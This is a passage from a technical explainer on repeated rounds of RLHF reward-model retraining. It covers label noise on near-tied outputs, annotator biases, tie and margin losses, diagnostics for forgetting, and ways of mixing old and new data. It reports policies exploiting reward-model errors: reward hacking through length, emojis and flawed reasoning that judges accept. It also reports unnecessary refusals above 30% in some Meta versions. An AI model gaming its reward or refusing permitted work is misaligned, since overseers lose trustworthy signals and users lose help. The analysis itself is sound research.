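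Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, only version 12 failed to increase engagement. The reward model rated version 12's responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on prompts from users, well above the usual 50–65%, but in only 43.7% of cases on prompts from internal testers. In the trial, the number of people using the characters barely changed, and engagement per user fell by 2.9%.

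Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy overfitting the reward model. They then aimed for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, and never more than 65%, and the next three versions improved engagement again. The error did not persist through later rounds, so it seems to have been ordinary over-optimisation. The evidence is indirect because the data and the strength of training changed together, and engagement is an imperfect measure of quality.

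Meta also took precautions against errors that might build up over several rounds. Its annotators compared responses from different models, as well as rewritten responses, which kept some contrasts in the data that the latest policy alone might not have supplied. The developers tracked whether features such as emojis or stock phrases were more common in the preferred responses, and filtered out comparisons whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis. This filter stops the reward model from learning a crude preference for long answers, but it also removes the comparisons that could correct such a preference if the model already had one.

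## Noisier labels as outputs become harder to tell apart

Accurate labels do not always remove a reward model's errors, and labels tend to become less accurate in later rounds. In the first round, a labeller may compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and almost everyone picks the correct answer. A few rounds later, both answers may be correct, clear and polite, so the labeller must choose based on details.

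The gap in quality between outputs narrows because reinforcement learning makes outputs more alike and because many tasks have a ceiling on quality. For example, two correct answers to a sum are equally correct. If training improved every output equally, the gap would stay the same even though quality rose.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The average gap between two randomly chosen outputs is then 1.13, and labellers pick the better one about 73% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, they pick the better one 63% of the time, and at 0.25 only 57%, even if the average quality has improved.

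### How many votes a close pair needs

One remedy for an unreliable label is to ask several people and take the majority. The number of people needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| Quality gap | Chance that one label is right | Labels for a majority that is right 95% of the time | Average quality lost by trusting one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 10 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 42 | 0.19 |
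| 0.2 | 55% | 270 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 | 0.05 |

The figures assume that labellers vote independently and follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If P is the chance that one label is right, the number of labels is about

2.7 × P(1 − P) / (P − ½)²

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations above the mean that 95% of a bell curve falls below. For small gaps this comes to roughly 10.8 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels.

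The last column multiplies the gap by the chance of a wrong label. Wrong labels become more common as the gap shrinks, but each one does less harm because the two outputs are closer in quality.

### What a close pair can still teach

A label comparing two nearly tied outputs is a poor guide to which one is better, but it gives the most information about the size of the gap in reward between them. The standard measure of this information is Fisher information, which for the Bradley-Terry formula equals P(1 − P), where P is the probability that one output is preferred to the other. It is 0.25 when the gap is zero, 0.20 when the gap is 1 and 0.05 when the gap is 3.

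With n labels, the typical error in the estimated gap is 1 / √(n × P(1 − P)). For a near-tie, a hundred labels give a typical error of about 0.2. This is precise enough to distinguish a gap of 0.1 from a gap of 1, but when the true gap is 0.1, the majority will still favour the worse output about 31% of the time. When the true gap is 3, the majority of a hundred labels will almost certainly favour the better output, but the typical error in the estimated gap is larger, at 0.47.

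A reward model can also combine labels from different pairs whose answers differ in the same way. Suppose that including an example makes an answer 0.1 points better. The model can learn this as well from one label on each of 1,080 different pairs, where only one answer includes an example, as from 1,080 labels on a single such pair. Noise is more harmful when the remaining differences between outputs are too varied for any of them to recur that often.

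### Ratings and accuracy in successive batches

For *Llama 2* in 2023, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons. Annotators had to choose one of two answers and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". As the policy improved, the share of negligible or unsure ratings rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Meta's researchers attributed this to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good answers.

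Meta's reward models also did much worse on the close pairs:

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness comparisons | Safety reward model on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the annotators' labels, which are sometimes wrong. If every gap were 0.2, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 55% of labels, so the 54.7% accuracy on near-ties may be close to the best possible. Accuracy can therefore fall from batch to batch even if the reward model hasn't forgotten anything.

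Progress on safety can produce near-ties. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not, and the reward model agreed with the annotators 94.3% of the time. In another 47%, both answers were safe, and agreement was only 56.9%. If a policy stopped giving unsafe answers, nearly all its comparisons would be between two safe answers.

Bai and colleagues found a milder decline at Anthropic in 2022. Their final reward model reached 74% accuracy on comparisons of the initial model's outputs, 70% when the outputs were the highest-scoring of several (usually 16), and 67% on outputs from the repeated rounds. If the reward model were perfect, these accuracies would correspond to gaps of about 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. But it was not perfect, and the researchers point out that it also had fewer high-quality outputs to learn from and that better outputs may take more skill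 to judge. They had also discarded every comparison given the weakest preference rating, so these accuracies exclude the closest pairs.

Agreement between people is a more direct measure, because it doesn't depend on a reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). When the researchers compared pairs of summaries themselves, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest kind of pair, a summary from an early model and one written by a person. They agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest kind, two varied samples from one policy trained by reinforcement learning.

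These percentages understate how often each person was right. If two people independently pick the better summary with probability p, they agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time. Agreement of 65% therefore means each is right about 77% of the time, and agreement of 80% means about 89%. These accuracies are upper limits, because the average accuracy is lower if some pairs are harder than others.

More recent studies have measured disagreement in whole datasets, not from round to round. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in one public dataset and 24% in another, both with several annotators per pair, leaving out pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. Simulations of repeated rounds, such as the one by Wolf and colleagues, often avoid the problem because a gold reward model supplies the labels.

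### Disagreement that is not noise

Harder prompts, as well as a narrow gap between outputs, can make labels unclear. Meta asked its annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. The reward scores of answers to the newer prompts fell, which suggests that the prompts did become harder. The rise in unsure ratings therefore reflects both the prompts and the policy. Bai and colleagues suspected a similar effect, because crowdworkers who had done the task many times might have steered towards more esoteric conversations.

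Labellers' standards can also drift. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including, in most batches, comparisons between summaries from the same early model and human-written ones. The share of labellers who preferred the model's summaries stayed roughly constant, so a general shift in standards probably didn't affect the labels much.

People also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* examined a sample of disputed pairs and found that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as how long or complex an answer should be, or a prompt with more than one reasonable reading. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the disputed pairs in one dataset and 44% in the other. Asking more people about such a pair measures how opinion is divided but does not reveal a single correct answer.

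Some labellers may have no preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research going back to Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues think that clear differences in quality usually produce stable preferences, and they worry more about ambiguous questions and questions of value. If they are right, labellers should lack a preference more often as clear differences in quality disappear.

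One paper proposes asking the same person the same question again in a later session, or in different words. Someone with a real but unusual taste should answer consistently, while someone with no preference should not. However, removing the most inconsistent annotators from ratings of how harmful prompts were changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that those annotators leaned in a particular direction rather than answering at random.

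### Biases that more labels cannot average out

A consistent bias does more harm as the quality gap narrows. Suppose answer A is better by 0.1 points, but answer B is longer and labellers favour longer answers by the equivalent of 0.3 points. They will choose B about 55% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a majority of 270 labellers would choose B 95% of the time. If A were better by a full point, 67% of labellers would choose A despite the same bias.

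Lambert lists several common biases of this kind. Labellers often prefer longer answers and certain formats, and the beginning of an answer can influence their choice disproportionately. They may also prefer answers that flatter or agree with them. Lambert considers the length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than the others.

The order of the responses can also affect labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from three to five annotators per pair. The second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Most of this gap came from slight preferences, which favored the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. This is consistent with position bias mattering most in close pairs, but stronger models may also have written the second response more often.

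In later rounds, close pairs give labellers little reason to overrule biases like these, which can therefore become self-reinforcing errors.

### What noisy labels do to the next reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for labellers being unsure about near-ties. If they split 52.5% to 47.5%, the reward model can fit this accurately with a reward gap of 0.1. Careless mistakes are different because they also affect clear pairs. If 20% of all labels flip at random, the share choosing the better answer at a gap of 3 falls from 95% to 77%. The best-fitting gap then shrinks from 3 to 1.2, and a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3.

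Flips like these preserve the order of the answers but compress their scores, which has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. This calculation assumes unlimited data. With a limited set of comparisons, the reward model can also memorise wrong labels and learn false patterns from them.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, measured the damage by flipping training labels at random. They trained reward models of 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on Skywork, a carefully filtered dataset:

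| Labels flipped | Trained on Anthropic's data, accuracy on similar comparisons | Trained on Skywork, accuracy on the RewardBench test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 83.9% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 60.6% |

Flipping labels could do more damage to the cleaner dataset because more of its labels were reliable to begin with. Anthropic's data probably contained many unreliable labels before any were flipped, and the paper cites an estimate of 20–30%. The experiment may still overstate the harm done as outputs become more similar in quality, because random flips affect clear pairs as often as close ones. In later rounds of RLHF, most errors should fall on close pairs, where choosing the wrong output does little harm.

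The same researchers also sorted comparisons by how a reward model's loss on them changed during training. They called a pair ambiguous if the loss fluctuated and the model's predictions were close to random, and many of these pairs were hard for people too. A policy trained against a reward model trained only on ambiguous pairs beat the reference answers on 25% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 47%. When the reward model was trained on pairs with consistently low loss, the policy won on 41% and lost on 22%. With the full dataset, it won on 32% and lost on 25%.

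Deleting labels that disagree with the reward model's predictions may remove the ones that would correct its errors. A model that selects its own training data tends to keep the labels that match its existing mistakes, so a developer who repeatedly lets the current reward model choose the data for the next one risks reinforcing those mistakes. With 40% of labels flipped, a reward model that filtered its own data reached 67.6% on RewardBench, against 64.4% with no filtering. Accuracy rose to 74.4% when two reward models filtered each other's data and trained on easier pairs first.

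### Whether near-ties are worth collecting

Meta's researchers argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. Their claim is supported by the fact that confusing two nearly equal answers does little harm, while rewarding a much worse one can do a lot. They did not test it by training policies against reward models that differed only in their accuracy on clearly different or nearly equal answers.

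The *Two Minds* results support the same conclusion, but other experiments suggest that a reward model needs some difficult pairs. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers how confident they were and found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including. Excluding labels from the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested this more directly using the same OpenAI comparisons. In one pair, all 22 labellers chose the same summary, while in another they split 11 to 11. The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random.

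The reward model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate, and the one trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate. Its scores also best matched experts' ratings of how coherent summaries were and how well they selected important content. For coherence, the rank correlation was 0.54 with the spread, 0.35 with high agreement and −0.13 with low agreement. The model trained on high-agreement pairs did better on factual consistency, at 0.75 against 0.35 for the spread.

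Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a reward model can learn superficial lessons from pairs with an obvious winner. If every losing summary is ungrammatical, for example, the model can succeed by checking only the grammar. Policies trained against the four reward models followed a similar pattern, with the spread giving the best results and low agreement the worst. But the researchers judged those policies by how many words and phrases their summaries shared with a reference summary, which is a weak measure of quality.

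Near-ties therefore seem useful in a mixed dataset but harmful when they make up all of it. As the policy improves, training only on the latest data moves closer to using nothing but near-ties, while pooling keeps older pairs with clearer winners. Meta's claim also becomes less useful in late rounds, because once the policy rarely produces a clearly bad answer, most of the remaining improvement has to come from small differences. A reward model that cannot detect those differences cannot reliably guide the policy.

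### Letting labellers call a tie

If labellers can call a tie, they no longer have to guess. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry formula to ties in 1967 by adding a threshold, t:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − gap))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(t + gap))

Here the gap is A's quality minus B's, and the remaining probability is the probability of a tie. With a threshold of 0.5, labellers call a tie on 24% of pairs with a gap of 0.1 and 5% of pairs with a gap of 3. *TODO* (2024) builds on this work with a method for training language models on three-way labels. Labelling a pair as a tie trains the reward model to give the two outputs similar scores, whereas a forced choice between equal outputs pushes their scores apart in a random direction.

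However, labellers can use a tie option to avoid thinking. NVIDIA left it out for *HelpSteer2-Preference* because it wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. This partly worked, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where they had given both responses the same helpfulness rating. But 22% of the pairs averaged out to no preference, and NVIDIA excluded them from training.

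Discarding near-ties reduces noise, but it also removes evidence that could correct errors such as the undeserved bonus for numbered lists. Labellers see little difference between otherwise equal answers with and without a list, so those comparisons are discarded too.

Reward models trained without ties tend to predict a winner even when people judge two answers to be equal. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average 66% chance of winning when most annotators had called a tie, compared with 79% when they had agreed on a winner. Training on every annotator's label separately lowered these figures to 58% and 67%, which made the model less confident overall but did not widen the gap in confidence between ties and clear preferences.

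### Strength ratings and margins

Many developers ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer, although Lambert notes that they often reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. Meta used the strength by adding a margin, m, to the loss:

−log P, where P = 1 / (1 + e^(m − gap))

The gap is the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 with no margin, but with a margin of 1 the gap must reach 2 for the same loss, so training pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart. Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model, one running from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better / unsure", and the other from 3 to 0.

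| Annotator's rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins improved accuracy mainly on already easy pairs, by up to 1.6 points. They barely affected accuracy on near-ties, and the large margin may have slightly reduced it. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, so a developer who introduced them between rounds would also change the reward's effective scale. Meta's researchers warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to this kind of change in the scores.

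*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared a margin loss with a simpler alternative that multiplies the plain loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. This has the same effect as including the stronger preferences two or three times. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the weighted loss scored 92.7%. Weighting reduces the influence of near-ties without discarding them, but it cannot make their labels more accurate.

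### Harder prompts and more varied pairs

A developer can also try to widen the gaps between outputs by choosing prompts that match the policy's current ability. If a policy solves a certain kind of problem 95% of the time, two attempts will include one success and one failure in only 9.5% of cases. This share rises to 50% on harder problems that the policy solves half the time, but falls back to 9.5% on problems so hard that it solves them only 5% of the time.

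Meta's harder prompts did not stop the rise in unsure ratings, although the rise might have been steeper without them. Harder prompts can also make labelling less reliable, because people may miss the error that makes one of two sophisticated answers worse. In *Diverging Preferences*, factual or other errors contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the disputed pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

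Another approach is to compare outputs from different sources. Meta drew each pair from two versions of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are. Stiennon and colleagues mixed sources more widely. In the final reward model's training data, roughly two-fifths of the comparisons included a summary written by a person, and only about 13% were between two samples from the same reinforcement-learning policy. Agreement was 80% on the easiest pairs and 65% on the hardest, which suggests that the choice of source can make labels much more reliable.

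However, a wide gap between outputs can also make comparisons less useful. If one answer always comes from an older, weaker version of the policy, the reward model may learn to recognise that version's style instead of its faults. It also learns less about how to compare the current policy's own outputs. Raising the temperature makes outputs more varied, but some of the variation comes from mistakes that the policy would not normally make.

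### Repeated labels, experts and AI judges

Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This probably understates the improvement, because the researchers' own labels were noisy. If labelers and researchers were all independently right 83% of the time on every pair, a majority of three labelers would be right 92% of the time but would agree with a researcher only 78% of the time. Majority voting helps far less with near-ties. At a gap of 0.2, three votes raise accuracy only from 55% to 57%.

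OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison anyway, to cover more comparisons. This is often the better use of a fixed budget, because three labels on one pair give as much information about quality gaps as one label on each of three equally close pairs, but the three pairs cover more prompts and more kinds of difference. Repeated labels are more valuable for test sets and for finding out whether people disagree because of carelessness or taste.

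NVIDIA used its repeated labels to filter the data. It kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs where even those differed widely. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dropping pairs whose labels averaged out to no preference raised it to 0.88. Removing dissenting labels always increases agreement, so much of this rise is automatic and does not show how much more accurate the remaining labels were.

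Expert labellers do not necessarily remove the noise. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from one early model, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Discussion raised agreement between researchers to about 95%, though some of that increase may reflect one person persuading another, and discussing every pair would be far too slow for a million comparisons. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who received less checking and training, agreed with researchers only about 63% of the time.

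Experts should help more when telling two answers apart requires specialist knowledge. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that ordinary human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators did so about 64% of the time. The AI figure is now out of date, as models have improved greatly since 2024.

An AI judge can label far more pairs than people can, and it does not get tired. But averaging repeated labels from one judge cannot remove the biases they share. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues contrast their annotators' five-point preference for the second response with a 2023 finding that answer order swayed GPT-4 and Claude in 25–75% of cases. Showing the judge each pair in both orders can expose this bias, but not a preference for length or style.

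Gooding and Mansoor suggest using automatic labels for pairs with an obvious winner and human labels for the subtle ones. This would save money, but the human labels would then come mostly from near-ties and look much noisier than before. A program that checks math or programming answers can supply some of the automatic labels, but when both answers are correct, someone still has to judge which one explains the solution better.

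## Telling the failures apart

The failures of retraining need different remedies but often produce the same symptoms. A reward model can become less accurate on test comparisons because it has forgotten something, because the labels have become noisier, or because the prompts have become harder. The policy's reward is even less informative, because policy training is meant to raise it and it can keep rising during any of the failures.

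Ordinary bugs can look like these failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes several that make the training reward climb while quality on independent tests falls. In one, the training and testing programs format the same prompt differently, so format errors appear in testing but never in training. A developer who has not ruled this out could easily blame the reward model.

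### Three reward models tested on three rounds

A developer can narrow down the causes by holding out some comparisons from every round and testing every reward model on all of them. The accuracies below are invented for illustration:

| Case | Reward model | Round 1 pairs | Round 2 pairs | Round 3 pairs | Average over rounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 74% | 65% | 58% | 74% |
| A | 2 | 69% | 73% | 64% | 71% |
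| A | 3 | 62% | 66% | 73% | 67% |
| B | 1 | 74% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| B | 2 | 74% | 68% | 58% | 71% |
| B | 3 | 74% | 68% | 59% | 67% |

A developer who tracked only the average would see the same decline in both cases. Case A is forgetting, since reward model 3 scores 62% on the round 1 pairs, where reward model 1 scored 74%. The pairs and labels are the same for both models, so neither noisier labels nor harder prompts can explain the drop. A change in the labelling guidelines could explain it, because the newest model's preferences might then be correct where they differ from the old labels. To check, the developer can ask current labellers to relabel a sample of the round 1 pairs.

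In case B, every model does badly on round 3, including the one trained on that round's data. The developer can have new people label those pairs without seeing the original labels. If two people agree on a share A of the pairs, and all the pairs are equally hard, even a perfect reward model would match only this share of the labels:

½ × (1 + √(2A − 1))

If people agree with each other on 53% of comparisons, a reward model can match their labels at most 62% of the time. Reward model 3 scores 59%, close to that limit, so label noise is the likely cause. If people agree on 75%, the limit rises to 85%, and the same score means the reward model is failing to distinguish outputs that people can tell apart. That is the pattern to expect from harder prompts. The test can mislead, because people who all miss the same subtle mistake will agree with each other.

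Small differences in such a table mean little, because with 1,000 test comparisons per round, sampling error alone can move an accuracy by about 3 points in either direction.

### Meta's table for its AI characters

Nie and colleagues published a real table of this kind for the models behind Meta's AI characters. They trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected up to a given date in 2024. These are the accuracies on comparisons where annotators judged replies in existing conversations:

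| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The only failure visible in the table is that reward models became outdated quickly. The October model matched just 55.7% of the November labels, not far above guessing. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, older models scored only 50–55% on later batches. The table shows no real forgetting, since the December model did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. It also gives no sign that labels became noisier, because each model scored 72–74% on the newest batch in its training data.

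Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to keeping their labelling guidelines nearly constant. Pooling data probably helped too, but every model in the table used it, so the table doesn't show what would have happened with training on only the latest data.

They also found that noisy test labels can hide a change in the reward model. If test labels are right 62% of the time, a 4-point change in true accuracy moves measured accuracy by only 1 point. In their experiment, three annotators labelled each pair, and one reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair. Training raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when the test also used one random label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Unanimous pairs are therefore better for detecting forgetting, but they leave out most close calls, so a developer still needs the other pairs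 to see whether close calls are becoming more common.

### Harder prompts or closer outputs

In Meta's *Llama 2* data, the outputs being compared became more similar and the prompts became harder, with the difficulty inferred from a fall in the answers' reward scores. Nie and colleagues found that such scores are an unreliable measure of difficulty. Longer conversations got systematically lower scores, and choosing prompts with low average scores produced four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. The average *Llama 2* example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, so length may explain some of the fall in scores.

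Nie and colleagues instead looked for prompts where the scores of several answers varied widely. This avoids comparing scores between prompts, but it would miss a prompt so hard that every answer fails in the same way.

In a cleaner test, the old and new policies would each answer both the old and the new prompts. If labellers disagree more about the new policy's answers even on the old prompts, the outputs have become closer to each other. If they disagree more on the new prompts whichever policy answers, the prompts are the cause.

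### Comparing policies several rounds apart

Oscillation is easier to detect in the policies than in the reward models. In the length example with the weaker penalty, the first three rounds produced answers of 225, 69 and 264 words, and quality peaked at 200 words. Labellers would therefore prefer version 3 to version 2, but version 1 to version 3. A developer who compared each version only with the one before it would count version 3 as an improvement. Comparing it with version 1 shows that it recovered only part of the quality lost in round 2, and the lengths show that answers went from too short to too long.

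One bad round followed by a partial recovery would give the same ranking. Oscillation is a more likely explanation if the developer can find a property, such as length, that keeps swinging past its best value.

Circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, can also produce a version 3 that beats version 2 but loses to version 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that repeated training on such preferences can cycle without settling if each round stays close to the latest policy. Comparing versions 1 and 2 distinguishes this from over-correction. If version 1 wins, the three versions have a consistent order, as over-correction would produce. If version 2 wins, no ranking by quality fits the results.

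Testing against a fixed opponent can show whether small wins are adding up. Before launch, people preferred each new version of Meta's characters to the previous one only 50.2–52.5% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7, so the policy was evidently improving rather than cycling. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a gain of 0.36 points, while four successive wins at 52.5% would add up to 0.40. Such sums are approximate, as Bai and colleagues warn that two successive leads of 2 points may amount to an overall lead of less than 4.

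Nie and colleagues also tracked features of the outputs across all 15 versions. Unnecessary refusals on internal prompts exceeded 30% around versions 5 and 6, then settled near 20%. Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12 and later returned to more moderate levels. Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting, but developers corrected the emoji spike by changing the labelling guidelines and the data. Neither feature shows the repeated swings that would indicate oscillation.

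### Fresh labels from outside the loop

The cross-round table can look healthy despite a self-reinforcing error. For example, if nearly all the policy's answers contain numbered lists, the test pairs from each round will provide as little information about lists as the training pairs do.

The developer needs pairs made for the purpose, such as the same answer with and without a list, and labels from people who did not help to produce the training data. In the earlier example, the reward model gave lists an undeserved 0.5 points, so it predicted that 62% of labellers would choose the list when only half would. About 130 such pairs would have roughly an 80% chance of exposing this error. The 10,000 ordinary comparisons contained about the same number of pairs that could reveal it. Outside labellers also help if the original ones caused the error, for example because their guidelines favoured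 lists, but they cannot expose a bias that most people share.

A habit that spreads from round to round does not always come from the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so the model could not reward emojis directly. The policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they began cleaning the training prompts as well.

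Some errors appear only once the policy starts to exploit them. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes reward models that gave longer answers higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Tests and precautions before policy training often failed to prevent this, so the developers monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model when answers grew longer without solving more tasks or showing deeper reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends a broader search for outputs that earn unusually high rewards but have little independent support. Such outputs would be good candidates for outside labelling.

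### Anthropic's split-data test and shift estimate

In 2022, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against only the first reward model, so they could use the second to test the first. The two models' scores diverged, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first reward model. They repeated the test with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

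Scores from different reward models are not directly comparable, so the researchers subtracted each model's mean score on a fixed set of several thousand samples. Developers can also use a fixed set to detect nonstationarity. If the differences between the samples' scores change after retraining, the reward has changed, regardless of what the policy does. Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores for a related purpose.

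The split-data test needs no new labels, but Bai and colleagues considered it less rigorous than having people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. When crowdworkers did this for the policies from the repeated rounds, the reward model turned out to have greatly overestimated the improvement. Four measurements of the same snapshots helped to locate the error:

| Measurement | What a gap from the previous measurement indicates |
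|---|---|
| Reward model's score on held-out prompts during training | |
| Reward model's mean score on the crowdworkers' conversations | The conversations differ |
| Ratings calculated as if the reward model had picked every winner | The scores are miscalibrated even where the ranking is right |
| Ratings calculated from the crowdworkers' choices | The reward model picks different winners from people |

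The first gap was large and explained a significant part of the overestimate. On the held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' chats the snapshots being compared wrote every reply. Switching from scores to rankings made little difference, so most of the remainder presumably came from the reward model choosing different winners. The method cannot show why, because forgetting and a lack of relevant training data would both widen this last gap.

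### Meta's checks on Llama 2

Meta's developers chose between candidate policies mainly by their reward models' scores, and had people evaluate the major versions. To detect over-optimisation, they also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public comparison datasets. They saw no divergence between the scores and suggested that repeated updates might be preventing it. This is weak evidence against over-optimisation, because Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on public datasets, so the general model probably shared some of their data and errors.

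A second check compared the old and new policies in the next labelling round. Labellers' choices between them showed whether the new version had got worse, on new prompts and without extra labelling. However, an overall win can hide a loss on a rare task, such as the third version's weaker rhymes, so a developer would need to sort the results by type of prompt to catch it.

### Shared errors and ageing tests

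According to *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Anthropic's two reward models could share mistakes because both started from language models pretrained on the same data. Shared pretraining data limits how much the reward models can differ, even if they learn from separate comparisons.

Judges from different companies can share errors too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgement of four models: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Training still collapsed late, as it had with a single judge, because the policy learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong. This is a harder test than using a judge only as a monitor, since the policy was optimised against all four. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that judges built from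 related data, architectures and preference signals can share the errors that optimisation finds. Agreement between reward models is therefore only weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

Fixed test sets can also become outdated as the policy changes. A test set from round 1 remains useful for detecting forgetting, but by round 5 it may contain few outputs like those the policy now produces, so a reward model could score well on it and still misjudge current outputs. Nie and colleagues periodically renewed the prompts they used to compare policies, which keeps a test relevant but makes its results hard to compare with earlier ones. Adding a new test set each round while keeping the old ones avoids this problem but requires more labels. Even then, a developer who keeps choosing reward models by their accuracy on the same old pairs will gradually select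 models that fit the quirks of those pairs.

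## Ways of mixing old and new data, and what experiments found

By round 5, a developer has five batches of comparisons, and only the newest reflects the current policy. The older batches may contain comparisons that the newest lacks, such as those between rude and polite answers. Before retraining the reward model, the developer has to decide how much of each batch to use.

### Five ways to build the training set

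The table applies if every round adds 10,000 comparisons and the developer trains a fresh reward model each time, with one pass through the data.

| Method | What the reward model trains on | Comparisons used in round 10 | Newest batch's share in round 10 | Comparisons processed over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-only training | The current round | 10,000 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Sliding window | The most recent rounds, here three | 30,000 | 33% | 270,000 |
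| Pooling | Every round so far | 100,000 | 10% | 550,000 |
| Fixed-size sample | An equal random sample from every round, with a constant total | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Reweighting | Every round so far, with some comparisons counting more than others | 100,000 | Depends on the weights | 550,000 |

All five methods need the same number of new labels, so they differ in how much compute they use and which data they leave out. With a window of three rounds, training in round 4 leaves out the comparisons from round 1, along with any rule found only in them. A fixed-size sample includes data from every round, but in round 10 it takes only 1,000 comparisons from each, so the developer leaves out 9,000 of the 10,000 new labels it just paid for.

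Pooling old and new data uses every label, but training takes more compute each round. It also relies on the old labels still being correct, which they may not be if the labelling guidelines have changed.

### How pooling dilutes the newest batch

With equal batches, the newest one makes up 1/k of the pool in round k. A developer can offset this by counting each new comparison several times:

| Round | Comparisons in the pool | Newest batch's share | Weight per new comparison that restores its share to half | Effective number of comparisons after weighting |
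|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 1 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 33% | 2 | 26,667 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 20% | 4 | 32,000 |
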